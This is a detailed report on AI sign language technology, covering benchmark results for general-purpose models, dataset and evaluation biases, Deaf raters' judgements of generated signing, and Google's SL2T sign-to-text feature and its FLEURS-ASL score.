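Tanzer gave the same 40 sentences to three general-purpose models, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro. None scored above 0.4 BLEU. Gemini translated the sentence about Taxi and Cheers as "I am learning sign language." It translated a sentence about new ways to study the brain as "You must think! Use your brain!", presumably because the sign for "brain" points to the head. The models received only one frame per second, which would miss many signs entirely.

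GPT-4o and Claude produced translations that had nothing to do with the signing, yet scored about 32 on BLEURT, almost half the human score. A system can therefore score in the low thirties without understanding any of the signing.

Researchers have since tested newer models on several tasks. The table gives the results for the Gemini and GPT models that did best on each task.

| Task | Gemini | GPT | Comparison |
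|---|---|---|---|
| Translate ASL instructions (How2Sign) | 2.5 Pro: 1.4 BLEU | GPT-5: 0.1 BLEU | Specialised system: 15.5 BLEU |
| Translate varied ASL videos (OpenASL) | 2.5 Pro: 3.8 BLEU | GPT-5: 1.6 BLEU | Specialised system: 20.8 BLEU |
| Name a single ASL sign | 2.5 Pro: 24% | GPT-5: 16% | Specialised system: 90% |
| Choose the meaning of a Chinese sign from four options | 2.5 Pro: 48% | GPT-5: 57% | People: 97% |
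| Identify a Dutch sign from 96 meanings | 3.1 Pro: 29% | GPT-5: 16% | Hearing non-signers: 42% |

The translation results come from Hu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Attention-Steered Vision-Language Models for Sign Language Translation*. They built their specialised system by training a small general-purpose model, InternVL-2.5-1B, on ASL videos with English text. Without this training, a model from the same family with eight times as many parameters scored only 0.06 BLEU on How2Sign. General-purpose models evidently can learn to translate signing, but they had not learned it from their developers' training data.

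Hu and colleagues found that, after ordinary training, their model wrote fluent English while much of its visual attention was on the background and the signer's clothes. Attention weights are only a rough guide to what a model relies on. The researchers added two penalties, which steered the model towards the hands and face and towards moments of fast movement, respectively.

In *Sign Language Recognition in the Age of LLMs*, Javorek, Honzík and colleagues (2026) set what should be an easier task, naming one ASL sign in a short clip. The comparison with the specialised system is a little unfair, because that system had trained on the 300 possible signs and only had to choose among them. When the team listed all 300 in the prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 24% to 32%, still far from 90%. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 16% with eight frames per clip to 12% with 64. The team could not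 tell whether the companies had used the test videos in training, so even these scores may be too high.

*CNSL-bench* (Zhao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 6,707 signs from China's official sign language dictionary. GPT-5 chose the right meaning 90% of the time from a written description of what the hands do, 67% from a drawing and 57% from a video. Guessing would give 25%. The wrong options were random, so a model could sometimes rule them out without knowing the sign.

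The Dutch test, in *The Visual Iconicity Challenge* (Keleş, Özyürek and colleagues, 2025), measures how well a viewer can work out a sign's meaning from its appearance. Two-thirds of its 96 signs, such as the one for "telephone", resemble what they mean. A deaf signer of Turkish Sign Language who didn't know the Dutch one identified 57. Four hearing students who knew no sign language each saw a quarter of the signs and identified 40 between them. Gemini 3.1 Pro identified 28, up from 17 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, while GPT-5.4 did no better than GPT-5.

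Companies have released stronger models since these tests, and Gemini's improvement suggests that some of the scores are already out of date. But a newer model's ability to describe video would be weak evidence that it can translate signing. Tanzer recalls several people who tried a few signs on a new model and announced that it understood sign language, when the context had revealed the answer or the translation was completely wrong.

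### A review of 101 papers

Desai and colleagues wanted to know which choices researchers were making across the field. They searched a preprint server for computer science papers from January 2021 to November 2023 that contained the term "sign language", and found 222. They kept papers on systems that take signing as input, and excluded reviews, work on avatars, and unpublished preprints from 2021 and 2022. Two team members classified each paper, and a third settled disagreements. Of the 101 remaining papers, 51 were from 2023.

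Desai and colleagues identified four biases, one of which concerns the reasons researchers give for their work. In 64 papers, the main motive was to remove communication barriers between deaf people and hearing society. Desai and colleagues agree that such barriers exist, but object that many papers treat deaf people as isolated and in need of rescue by technology. They also think the emphasis on translation into speech or text crowds out other uses, such as tools for studying how sign languages work.

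The data are also biased. The papers used 43 public datasets. Sixteen had only deaf or hard-of-hearing contributors, 11 had a mixture, three had only interpreters, and 12 did not specify who was signing. But 41 of the 60 papers on continuous signing used the three interpreter-only datasets, so counting datasets overstates how well this research represents Deaf signers.

The third bias is in the labels. Almost none of the papers that used glosses explained the rules behind them. Systems that predict glosses from different datasets may therefore be doing different tasks, even though the papers call these tasks recognition or translation.

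Fourth, new systems inherit the weaknesses of older ones. Of the 59 papers that used video or images, 42 started with a pretrained model, and 24 of those models had learned only from material without signing, such as photographs and videos of human actions. An earlier study had found that a model trained on action videos recognised signs no better than chance. None of the papers measured whether starting with such a model improved results for some signs at the expense of others.

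Desai and colleagues attribute many of these choices to the dominance of hearing researchers who do not sign. This is plausible, but they did not classify the papers by who wrote them, so we cannot tell from the counts whether teams with Deaf members choose differently. Convenience and the cost of good data could produce the same pattern. Desai and colleagues, two of whom helped build a dataset that the review criticises, acknowledge that being deaf did not protect them from similar mistakes. They want Deaf researchers to lead the field, not just join projects that others have already designed.

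### What had changed by 2026

The counts cover research up to late 2023. The June 2026 survey by Ni and colleagues suggests that researchers now have more data but have not settled whom it represents. Alongside YouTube-ASL and OpenASL, newer collections include one with 14,041 sentences of daily communication in Auslan from 49 signers. Some large additions are much narrower. One has 486 hours of German news from 11 signers, and another has 76 hours of ASL news from a single person.

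Ni and colleagues found that most research still relies on a few benchmarks. They did not count how many papers used each dataset, so there is no newer figure to compare with the 41 out of 60. Their tables of well-known datasets give the number of signers but not whether those signers are deaf, and Ni and colleagues report that signers' backgrounds are rarely documented.

The survey team proposes a 24-field form for anyone who publishes a dataset. No Deaf signers had reviewed the form when the survey came out, although the team planned to ask for comments. Desai and colleagues had called for Deaf people to shape decisions from the beginning.

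### Poor results and missing tests

There is good evidence that current systems do worse with unfamiliar material. Tanzer's model scored 5.1 BLEU on How2Sign without training on it and 14.4 after training on other videos from the same collection. On FLEURS-ASL it scored 3.7 with no extra training, 4.9 after a little training on other interpreters and 6.3 after training on the interpreters in the test. A translation app has not been trained on a new user's signing, so that user is in the situation that produced the lowest scores, while many published results come from conditions closer to those that produced the highest.

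Evaluations report no separate results for many groups of signers. Ni and colleagues estimate that about 10% of people are left-handed, but datasets seldom record which hand a signer favours. Tanzer's model scored 4.7 BLEU on the one left-handed interpreter, well within the range for the others. This is mildly reassuring, but one skilled interpreter in a studio cannot represent all left-handed signers. Desai and colleagues point out that people also sign with one hand when they are holding something.

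Test designers sometimes leave out regional signs on purpose. *CNSL-bench* uses only standard Chinese signs so that every question has one clear answer. This makes the scoring fairer, but the test cannot show how well a model would work for someone who learned a local sign. Ni and colleagues report that datasets rarely document regional variation within a language.

Recruiting a more varied group of signers may not solve the problem, because a dataset could include Black signers without including Black ASL. Black ASL developed among Black Deaf Americans, many of whom attended segregated schools, and has some signs of its own. Desai and colleagues describe two large ASL collections that could lose such signs. In one, contributors copied a model signer. In the other, the organisers discarded any sign that was not already on their list, and ASL dictionaries have historically favoured the signing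 of white people. Nobody has used these collections to show how much worse software does with Black ASL, because discarded signs cannot appear in the results.

Few datasets report age, so it is also hard to tell whether they include children or older people. FLEURS-ASL has little variation in age, and its five interpreters are all working professionals. Keleş and colleagues note that deaf children learn where to place a sign before they master its handshape, and that the models they tested also did worse on handshapes than on locations. Children may therefore be least precise in the part of a sign that software recognizes worst. Older signers may use signs that younger people have dropped, or move their fingers less freely. Both difficulties seem likely, but only tests with these groups could show how serious they are.

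Conversations among several signers are another gap. At a family dinner, software would have to detect who is signing, follow two people who sign at once, and identify which remark a reply refers to. The six test collections in the first table mostly consist of one person signing to a camera. The Auslan collection of daily communication may be closer to real conversation, but its sentences are separate, so good results on them would not show that a system could follow a whole exchange.

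Tanzer warns that common pose landmarks leave out the tongue and cannot properly represent someone with an unusual number of fingers or differently formed hands. A system that receives only these landmarks will miss information from such signers, and developers can know this from its design, without a large trial.

The largest gap is in language coverage. The survey includes 35 sign languages, fewer than one in five of the national sign languages that the World Federation of the Deaf counts. Research is concentrated on a few, especially American, British, Chinese and German. South Asian, African, Indigenous and village sign languages are largely missing.

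YouTube-SL-25, a collection of captioned videos in more than 25 sign languages, gives developers broader training material. *Lost in Translation, Found in Embeddings* (2025) describes a model trained on it that beat the previous best published score of 3.9 BLEU on FLEURS-ASL, without being trained on that test set. Because the training videos included ASL and the test covers only ASL, the result shows how the model performs on unfamiliar ASL videos, but not how well it translates the other sign languages it was trained on.

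## Deaf raters and automatic scores for machine-generated signing

Generated signing is harder to score than translated text because sign languages have no standard written form in which to compare it with a reference. Researchers can measure how closely the movement matches a recording of a human signer, have software translate the signing back into text, or ask Deaf signers to rate it. The first two methods are cheaper, but in one comparison a common measure of movement ranked three systems in the reverse of the order Deaf raters gave them.

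### From text to a moving figure

The simplest text-to-sign systems stitch together recordings of single signs. One of them, the open system sign.mt, was among those that Jiang, Leong and colleagues tested in *Meaningful Pose-Based Sign Language Evaluation* (2025). It uses rules to reorder the words of a sentence, drops some and turns the rest into glosses. It then looks up each gloss in a dictionary of recorded movements and joins the recordings, spelling out any word the dictionary lacks. Each handshape comes from a real person, but the recordings do not change to suit the sentence, so joining those for "truck", "tricycle" and "pass" would not show the tricycle on the truck's left.

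Other systems calculate the movement from a written description. The prototype in *Beyond Technical Metrics* (Liu, Kang and colleagues, 2026) converts a Chinese sentence into HamNoSys, a notation for handshape, place and movement, and then into positions of points on the body.

Neural systems learn the movement from examples of signing paired with text. In *SignGPT* (2026), Li, Dong and colleagues describe each frame of signing with 230 numbers, of which 216 give the positions of 72 joints and 10 describe the facial expression. The software compresses this motion into a sequence of codes. A language model learns to predict the codes from text, much as it would predict words, and a decoder turns them back into motion.

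All three methods produce a sequence of body positions. Developers can show the sequence as a skeleton, use it to move a 3D avatar, or pass it to an image model that draws a realistic person. The signing can therefore be good or bad however realistic the figure looks.

Systems that generate signing from glosses lose facial grammar before they produce any movement. They also lose what one hand does while the other is signing, as Kim, Huerta-Enochian and colleagues point out in *SignBLEU* (2024).

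A researcher whose team tested the main Chinese signing avatars writes in Sixth Tone that the avatars did well when the signs roughly followed Chinese word order, but struggled with simple sentences that involve space or simultaneous events, such as "fish are swimming in water".

### A back-translation score, step by step

Developers calculate a back-translation score in three steps:

1. The text-to-sign system generates signing from a sentence, such as "It will rain in the north tomorrow".
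2. A separate sign-to-text model, the recogniser, translates the signing into text.
3. A program compares this text with the original sentence, usually with BLEU-4.

*SignVerse-2M* (2026) applies these steps twice, once to the generated skeleton and once to the finished video, to check whether rendering the video loses any of the meaning.

A low BLEU-4 score may have nothing to do with the signing. Even if the recogniser translates perfect signing correctly, the score can be very low when the wording differs from the original. Recognisers also make mistakes. When Jiang and colleagues used a leading recogniser on recordings of human signers, it scored only 15.

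Scores also depend heavily on which recogniser the developers use. *Direct Translation Between Sign Languages* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports a BLEU-4 score of 15.6 for human signing in Chinese Sign Language, while an earlier project with a different recogniser and test set reported 2.3. A generated video that scored 8 would have about half the first human score and more than three times the second. Jiang and colleagues found that most research groups do not release the models others would need to repeat their evaluations.

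A recogniser also penalises correct signing that it was not trained on. If a generator uses a regional sign missing from the recogniser's training data, the recogniser will probably output the wrong word, and the generator will lose points for a sign that local viewers would understand. Developers who want a high score therefore have a reason to stick to signs in that data.

The opposite error is also possible. Imai, İnan and colleagues (2025), in *SiLVERScore*, imagine a system that should sign "Mary gave John a book" but moves the verb in the wrong direction, so that John gives the book to Mary. If the recogniser overlooks the direction, it could still output "Mary gave John a book", and the signing would get a perfect score despite telling viewers the wrong story. They do not measure how often this happens, but it is plausible, since some sign-to-text systems keep much of their score even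 when researchers cover the signer's hands or face. Such a recogniser would be unlikely to detect missing eyebrow raises in generated signing.

### Thirteen Deaf raters and three systems

Jiang and colleagues tested which automatic scores agree with Deaf people's ratings. They hired 13 native deaf signers, seven for Swiss German Sign Language, two for French Sign Language and four for Italian Sign Language, and gave them instructions in those languages. Five had never taken part in such an evaluation. The raters watched signing shown as moving skeletons and scored each translation from 0 to 100, giving 11,471 ratings of 2,650 examples.

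The examples came from a neural system called Sockeye, two versions of sign.mt, and recordings of human signers, which the team also converted to skeletons. Raters found the first version of sign.mt so frustrating, because it constantly fingerspelled words with missing signs, that the team made a second version that leaves those words out. The table shows average ratings and three of the automatic scores. For position error and hand distance, lower is better.

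| Source of the signing | Deaf raters | Position error | Tuned hand distance | Back-translation BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human signers | 76.6 | Not applicable | Not applicable | 15.1 |
| sign.mt, missing words left out | 30.1 | 1.65 | 4,509 | 6.9 |
| sign.mt, missing words fingerspelled | 22.0 | 0.60 | 5,172 | 3.5 |
| Sockeye | 5.1 | 0.29 | 11,880 | 3.4 |

Raters gave human signing a score of 77 even when it was shown as a skeleton, so the skeleton display cannot explain the low ratings for machine-generated signing. Sockeye and the fingerspelling version of sign.mt had almost the same BLEU-4 score, but the raters gave sign.mt more than four times as many points.

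Position error is the average distance between points on the generated body and the same points in a recording of a human signer. Sockeye scored best on this measure, and the version of sign.mt that raters preferred scored worst. This is probably because a figure that hardly moves stays close to the average arm position, while a clear sign made slightly too early is far from the recording in many frames.

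The tuned hand distance fixes some of these problems. It uses only the hands, trims the still frames at either end, adds a penalty for missing points, and stretches the two sequences in time so that similar movements line up. Jiang and colleagues chose these settings by testing how well 48 versions of the measure could find other ASL recordings of the same sign. The tuned measure had an average precision of 53%, compared with 27% for an existing measure of this kind.

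These measures all still depend on the recording. A correct translation that uses different signs gets a poor score, and the recorded signer may not be a good model. *Cripping AI* (2026) cites a survey of more than 10,000 deaf signers in China in which fewer than 10% could fully understand television interpreting, because hearing interpreters usually follow Chinese grammar. A system that closely imitated those interpreters would have a small position error even if few deaf viewers could fully understand it.

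Jiang and colleagues then correlated each score with the average rating of each sentence, across all the systems and within each one. The bottom row shows how well the raters agreed with each other.

| Score | All systems | sign.mt, words left out | sign.mt, fingerspelled | Sockeye |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position error | −0.41 | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Tuned hand distance | 0.76 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
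| Back-translation, BLEU-4 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.05 | −0.07 |
| Back-translation, BLEURT | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.46 |
| Back-translation, likelihood | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.58 |
| One rater with another | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.22 |

The tuned hand distance seems to match human raters almost perfectly in the first column, but it correlated only weakly with their preferences among sentences from the same system. Its high overall correlation probably comes mostly from the wide gap between Sockeye and sign.mt. The comparison covers only three systems, two of them versions of the same program, so it is weak evidence that the tuned distance would rank new systems correctly.

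Likelihood was more consistent. The researchers calculate the probability that the recogniser assigns to the original sentence, given the signing, instead of having it write a translation. This avoids penalising a good paraphrase. Jiang and colleagues recommend likelihood as a main score wherever a suitable recogniser exists, with human evaluation as the final check.

Scores that compare signing directly with text can also be misleading. One uses SignCLIP, a model that places signing and sentences in a shared mathematical space and measures how close they are. Human signing scored 74.2 on this measure, below both versions of sign.mt (75.6 and 76.5). SignCLIP's original training data did not include Swiss German Sign Language, which accounted for most of the ratings. Some measures designed to grade language learners also ranked the systems badly, though they worked moderately well within a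 single system.

The Deaf raters did not agree well either. After the team grouped the scores into seven bands, agreement between raters was 0.36 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When raters unknowingly scored the same translation twice, their agreement with themselves was only 0.49. Jiang and colleagues suspect that nobody has yet clearly defined a good translation into a sign language. One rater may object to missing information and another to clumsy movement. The raters agreed well enough about which systems were better, but one person's rating of one sentence is not a reliable target for any automatic score.

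### SignBLEU

SignBLEU is designed to capture information that a line of glosses leaves out. It scores annotations rather than video, with a separate channel for each hand, the head, the eyebrows and the mouth. A program divides the timeline wherever a signal starts or stops, then counts matches with a reference, both for sequences of signals within one channel and for combinations of simultaneous signals across channels. The formula combines these counts much as BLEU combines those for word sequences.

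If the truck is already in place, the reference for the question "Did the tricycle pass the truck?" has four signals: one hand stands for the truck, the other signs TRICYCLE and then moves past the truck, and the eyebrows stay raised throughout. If a system produces everything except the raised eyebrows, all its signals and combinations match the reference, but it has only three signals. The penalty for short output reduces its score to 100 × e^(1 − 4/3), or about 72, while its gloss-based score would be 100.

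Kim and colleagues validated SignBLEU in three ways. The first used collections of German, Korean and American signing with detailed annotations and written translations. They repeatedly compared random groups of sentences to see whether SignBLEU for the signing rose and fell with BLEU for the text. The best version of SignBLEU correlated with text BLEU at 0.42 for German, 0.33 for Korean and 0.70 for American signing, compared with 0.28, 0.31 and 0.61 for the best existing score. This is weak support, because text BLEU does not reliably measure meaning. The best version for each collection also left out the face.

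Next, four native signers ranked Korean Sign Language videos by similarity to a reference. On the 115 easier questions, ordinary BLEU for the hands matched their rankings best, and the signers said afterwards that they could have ignored the face. On 32 harder questions, where the candidates shared nearly all their signs with the reference, the versions of SignBLEU that included every channel matched the rankings better.

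Finally, 18 evaluators rated 53 machine translations for naturalness and fidelity. To keep a clumsy avatar from influencing the ratings, two experienced signers performed the machine's output, including its mistakes. SignBLEU agreed with the ratings better than the other scores did, but again its best versions used only the hands. The translations were of Korean emergency alerts and weather forecasts, in which the face may matter less than in conversation. Performing the faulty sentences was so laborious that Kim and colleagues advise others against it.

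SignBLEU could be useful for checking whether a system has planned the right signals. It cannot measure whether the finished figure performs them clearly, and it needs detailed annotations that few datasets have.

### SiLVERScore

Imai and colleagues designed SiLVERScore to avoid both annotations and back-translation. It uses a model trained to give matching videos and sentences similar representations. The model divides the video into short overlapping pieces, compares each piece with each word of the text, and combines the similarities into one score, without needing a reference video.

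Imai and colleagues tested whether SiLVERScore can be used to distinguish a video's own sentence from a random one, using Phoenix-2014T and CSL-Daily. The score was higher for the correct pair than for the random pair 99% of the time on both test sets, compared with 72% for BLEU-4 on Phoenix-2014T. But this is an easy test, since a random sentence usually has a quite different meaning, and even BLEU based on single words reached 95% and 99%.

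A harder test would use the Mary and John example, with two videos that differ only in who gives the book. Imai and colleagues use the example to motivate the score but do not report such an experiment. They found that SiLVERScore stays the same for more and less expressive signing, while BLEU falls as expressiveness rises. A score that ignored the face altogether could give the same result, so this does not mean that SiLVERScore takes expression into account, as they acknowledge.

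The tests of SiLVERScore used recordings of people signing and no human raters, so it is unknown whether the score can distinguish good generated signing from bad. SiLVERScore also needs training on each dataset. The team trained a related model on two ASL collections and tested it on a third, where it almost never found the right match.

### What viewers rated and what they understood

Most developers who consult signers ask for ratings or preferences. For *Signs as Tokens* (2024), five professional ASL signers and four professional signers of Chinese Sign Language rated how well generated signing matched a text. The new system averaged 5.3 out of 10 for ASL and 6.5 for Chinese Sign Language, compared with 1.4 and 2.7 for an older system. *SeRV* (2026) asked five professional ASL signers to choose the best of three avatars for each of 20 sentences.

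Because these viewers could read the sentence while they watched, they could judge which version came closest to it, but not whether someone without the text would have understood the signing. Other teams ask mainly about movement. The questionnaire for *SignFLIP* (2026) has one question about accuracy of meaning and three about smoothness, anatomy and the clarity of the hands. Li and colleagues had 12 Deaf ASL signers rate the smoothness and appropriateness of generated replies, and warn that smooth movement alone does not show that communication succeeded.

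*Towards AI-driven Sign Language Generation with Non-manual Markers* (Zhang, Shalev-Arkushin and colleagues, 2025) tested videos of a realistic synthetic signer with 30 deaf and hard-of-hearing people whose primary language was ASL. In one part of the study, participants rated how easy the videos were to understand. In another, to test their understanding, they translated each video into English before seeing the correct sentence, and three members of the research team scored the translations from 0 (no resemblance) to 4 (the same idea).

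When the system worked from glosses written by people, viewers rated only 21% of the videos easy or very easy to understand. Their translations of videos made this way averaged 3.15, where 3 means that the idea is clear apart from one error. The full system, which wrote its own glosses, averaged 3.42, and recordings of human signers averaged 3.89. Viewers evidently understood much of the signing that they found difficult. But the sentences were short, and every viewer had passed an ASL comprehension test to take part.

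Part of the difficulty came from the generated images. The team also ran real signers' movements through the same video generator, and viewers rated 60% of these videos easy to understand, with some complaining of blurred images and cut-off fingers. Better image models should help with those problems, but not with the further drop to 21% when the system also had to produce the movements.

Liu and colleagues found an error in the opposite direction. They worked with four Deaf co-researchers to design an evaluation of Chinese Natural Sign Language, which they distinguish from signing that follows Chinese word order. Twenty-four native signers watched clips of generated and human signing and paraphrased them. The paraphrases were correct for 24.5% of the generated clips and 37.6% of the human ones, but participants overestimated how well they had understood the generated clips, which the co-researchers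 called "pseudo-understanding".

Even the human clips scored low, so the test may have been strict, or single sentences may have been hard to follow without context. The gap between human and generated clips is therefore more informative than either percentage. It was widest for questions and negative sentences, where the generated signer often failed to coordinate the face and hands. Unlike human signing, generated signing also became more tiring to follow as sentences grew more complex. The system's technical score, which was the percentage of notation symbols it chose correctly (81%), did not reflect any of these problems.

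Viewers in one study understood more than their ratings suggested, while viewers in the other understood less, so developers can't simply adjust ratings to estimate understanding. False confidence is the more dangerous error, because a patient who wrongly believes they have understood an instruction has no reason to ask again. The participants seem to have weighed this risk. Eighteen of the 24 would accept generated signing for announcements in shopping centres and on public transport, but they rejected it for medical instructions and personal communication.

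### Adding facial grammar

Zhang and colleagues tried to restore some of the grammar that glosses lose. Along with the glosses, their system uses the language model GPT-4o to identify whether the sentence is a yes/no question, a question with a word such as "what" or "why", a negation, or a conditional. It then blends the matching expression into the signer's face. GPT-4o was usually right, but about a fifth of the sentences it labelled as negations were not. It tended to mislabel sentences that express negative feelings, such as "Why do you hate video games?", which could add an unwanted headshake.

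The facial expressions made no significant difference to understanding. Viewers' translations scored an average of 3.42 with them and 3.55 without. This seems to conflict with earlier studies of animated signing, in which viewers understood less without non-manual information, but the study's design may have hidden an effect. Each participant saw the three question sentences twice, once with expressions and once without, and learned the correct English after the first viewing. Viewers also rated the expressions acceptable or better in only 48.5% of cases, so the faces may have been too unclear to help.

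Some other work on faces concerns emotion, which is easier to judge without knowing a sign language. In *Empowering Sign Language Communication* (2024), 34 people, only five of whom signed, judged the sentiment of generated facial expressions. Such a test can show whether a face looks happy, but not whether the expression is grammatically correct.

More than facial grammar is missing. Zhang and colleagues' system translates each sentence separately, whereas *DiscoSign* (2026), a gloss translation system by Apple researchers, tracks where earlier sentences placed a person in the signing space.

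### Direct translation between sign languages

Two signers from different countries may share neither a sign language nor a written one. Software can translate between them using three systems in sequence. The first turns one person's signing into text, the second translates the text, and the third generates signing in the other language. Each system can add errors, and anything the text omits is lost. Wu and colleagues built a model that translates directly from one sign language to another and compared it with the three-system approach, using American, Chinese and German Sign Language.

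Few recordings exist of the same sentence in two sign languages, so the team made 112,324 training pairs of its own. For an ASL video with an English transcript, for example, software translated the English into Chinese and generated Chinese signing from it. The model learned to produce the original ASL from the generated Chinese signing.

The main test used 3,542 translation requests based on existing recordings. BLEU-4 here is a back-translation score, and motion error is the total distance, in metres, between the generated movement and a recording.

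| Direction | Chain, BLEU-4 | Direct, BLEU-4 | Chain, motion error | Direct, motion error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to American | 7.57 | 9.48 | 3.58 | 3.89 |
| German to American | 4.25 | 7.66 | 3.27 | 3.23 |
| American to Chinese | 8.10 | 10.09 | 3.70 | 3.34 |
| German to Chinese | 6.12 | 8.14 | 3.95 | 3.77 |
| American to German | 6.29 | 8.23 | 1.95 | 1.81 |
| Chinese to German | 9.68 | 13.55 | 2.47 | 2.23 |

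By this measure, the chain scored about 2 to 4 BLEU-4 points lower than the direct model. It also took longer, averaging 698 milliseconds per clip compared with 270, not counting the time to extract the movement from video or draw the result. On a larger set of generated source clips, the direct model scored about 2 points higher in five translation directions but slightly lower from German to American Sign Language.

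No signers rated the output, so these figures do not show how much meaning a viewer would lose. BLEU-4 compares the results as text, so it cannot measure the facial and spatial grammar that a direct route might preserve. The direct model had little chance to learn to preserve it, since the source signing in its training pairs came from text. Wu and colleagues put more weight on motion error, citing Jiang and colleagues' evidence for tuned distances. But Wu and colleagues used a different distance, and Jiang and colleagues found that such details can turn a strong correlation into a negative one.

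Some of the chain's disadvantage may also come from a fault in one of its parts. In a smaller test with more closely matched sentences, the chain produced the same output for all 76 Chinese source clips, which Wu and colleagues could not explain. Without the Chinese clips, the direct model had the higher motion error, 2.45 to the chain's 2.25. The direct model sometimes failed in the same way, producing identical signing from different sources for three of the 15 example clips that the team had picked before looking at any results.

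## Sign language tools already in public use

In August 2026 Google added sign-to-text translation to its new Pixel 11 phones. A person signs in ASL to the front camera, and English text appears on the screen. Google DeepMind built the translation model, SL2T (sign-language-to-text), and has disclosed more about it than most companies do about such products. For text-to-sign products, an organisation such as a railway or a broadcaster usually chooses the product on viewers' behalf.

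### From the camera to the text

Signers can use SL2T in two Google apps, Gboard and Live Transcribe. In Gboard, a phone keyboard, they can sign a web search, a message or a request to Google's AI assistant Gemini anywhere they would normally type. Live Transcribe captions the speech around the phone. At a pharmacy, for example, a signer could read the pharmacist's words as captions and sign a reply, which the pharmacist would read in English.

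The translation takes four steps:

1. The front camera films the signer.
2. A pose estimator on the phone, MediaPipe Holistic, finds points on the signer's body in each frame.
3. The phone sends the coordinates of these points to Google's server and discards the video.
4. SL2T translates the coordinates straight into English, without glosses, and sends back text while the person is still signing.

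For comparison, an earlier model by Tanzer, who later worked on SL2T, reduced each video frame to 255 numbers, with three coordinates for each of 85 points.

Before the launch, the phone news site Android Authority found the same division of work in Gboard, along with messages that help users be more visible to the camera. In the privacy notice described in Android Central's *Gboard could have a huge accessibility feature on the way*, Google promised that the video would never leave the phone and that it would delete the body points after translation. Google still receives the content of the message, as it would with any online translation, and the feature presumably needs an internet connection.

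SL2T uses MediaPipe Holistic to estimate poses, so it has the weaknesses that Tanzer had already pointed out in that program. If MediaPipe Holistic tracks a signer's hands incorrectly, that signer may get poor translations however good the translation model is.

### Training data and availability

Google DeepMind trained SL2T on more than 100,000 hours of data in over 50 sign languages. About a quarter of this is ASL, roughly 25 times as much as in YouTube-ASL, one of the largest public collections. The company reports that in its experiments, the model did better when trained on many languages together than on one. It did not say in its announcement how large the difference was, or how much of the data shows interpreters and how much shows Deaf people signing among themselves.

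At launch, the product translated only ASL, and only into English. It does not yet help British Sign Language users, even if its training data included that language. Gangwar (2026) adds in *The Pixel 11 Pro Fold can turn sign language into text* that Google offered the feature only in some countries.

On 1 December 2026, Google extended Gboard's sign language interpreter to certain other Pixel, Samsung and Motorola phones. According to Schenck (2026), in *Google expands Gboard’s sign language interpreter to new Pixel, Samsung, and Motorola*, the phones need Android 17 and Gemini Intelligence, a set of AI features that Google has brought to only a few recent models. Google charges nothing extra for the translation, but a signer with an older phone would have to buy a new one.

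### Google's earlier models

SL2T follows two narrower projects. The Daily Moth's *Google releases ASL fingerspelling recognition model* covers a model that reads fingerspelling, which Google promoted along with a new dataset. Such a tool could help someone enter a name or street address, but it could not translate a signed sentence, and the user would still have to compose the message in English.

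At its 2025 developer conference, Google announced SignGemma, part of its Gemma family of open models. Google designed it to translate many sign languages and to run on the user's device, but it worked best from ASL into English. Slator's *Google Invites Feedback for SignGemma, a New AI Sign Language Translation Model* reports that Google planned to release it publicly by the end of that year.

SL2T runs on Google's server, unlike models that researchers can download and test on thousands of videos to study where they fail. Outside researchers would probably have to test SL2T through a phone, one signer at a time, unless Google gave them special access. Google could also change the model between tests.

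### A score of 70 on FLEURS-ASL

Google DeepMind's main published result is a BLEURT score of 70 on FLEURS-ASL, the test set of short web articles that Deaf interpreters translated into ASL. The company describes the score as zero-shot, meaning that SL2T's training data included no FLEURS-ASL videos. The table compares this score with earlier results from Tanzer.

| Translator | Trained on FLEURS-ASL videos | BLEURT |
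|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, a general-purpose model | No | 32.2 |
| Tanzer's model | No | 37.2 |
| Tanzer's model | Yes, including the interpreters in the test | 42.2 |
| One Deaf translator | Not applicable | 64.6 |
| SL2T | No | 70 |

GPT-4o's translations were unrelated to the signing, so Tanzer's model was only slightly better than useless. SL2T is much better. Its score of 70 is hard to explain unless it recognizes most of what these interpreters sign.

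To tell if SL2T also beats the Deaf translator, we first need to know if they translated the same material. Tanzer divided FLEURS-ASL into training and test portions in several ways. In one, the signer-dependent division, every interpreter appears in both portions. Google DeepMind used the test portion of this division, and Tanzer took the Deaf translator's sentences from it too. But the translator did only 40 sentences, while SL2T's score presumably covers the whole portion. Tanzer cautions that a sample this small may not be representative, so the human score is not perfectly comparable with a model's.

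The mix of interpreters makes little difference. The translator had the same number of sentences from each of the five interpreters, although two of them signed 57% of the whole set. Weighting each interpreter by the number of sentences they signed would lower the translator's average from 64.6 to about 64.3. Luck probably doesn't fully explain SL2T's 5.4-point lead either, because the margin of error is around four points in each direction, judging by how much the translator's average varied between interpreters.

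The scoring method is a more serious problem. Yazdani and colleagues raised one system's BLEURT score by 5.3 points just by rewording its output, so SL2T's whole lead over the translator could come from wording that BLEURT scores more highly. A professional translator into English might also have scored higher.

SL2T may also have benefited from earlier exposure to the test sentences. The English sentences come from Wikipedia, and Tanzer warns that they, or even the interpreters, may have appeared in models' training data from the public web. The translations that Google DeepMind has published suggest that SL2T was not simply reproducing memorised text. It wrote that income tax is "collected" where the original has "levied", and it split the long sentence in two. General knowledge could still have helped. SL2T correctly spelled the names of two of the Cook Islands, Rarotonga and Aitutaki,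 but a model that already associates these names with the Cook Islands needs to recognise only a few of the letters. That knowledge would not help it spell the surname of the signer's neighbour.

Phone users sign in worse conditions than the FLEURS-ASL interpreters did. The interpreters recorded prepared translations against clean backgrounds with professional equipment. A person at a bus stop may hold the phone in one hand, sign with the other and change their mind halfway through a sentence. Google DeepMind says it worked on one-handed signing, fairness for left-handed signers and stopping the model from inventing text when nobody is signing. Its announcement gives no results for any of these, and FLEURS-ASL was not designed to test them. Tanzer asks people who use the test set not to exaggerate the significance of progress on it.

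### "Eats grey"

Google DeepMind published five of SL2T's translations, some with mistakes, beside the original English. In the worst of the five, the original describes a feathered, warm-blooded bird of prey that people believed "walked upright on two legs with claws like the Velociraptor". SL2T's version describes a warm-blooded creature that "eats grey", is covered in feathers and walks on two legs like a velociraptor.

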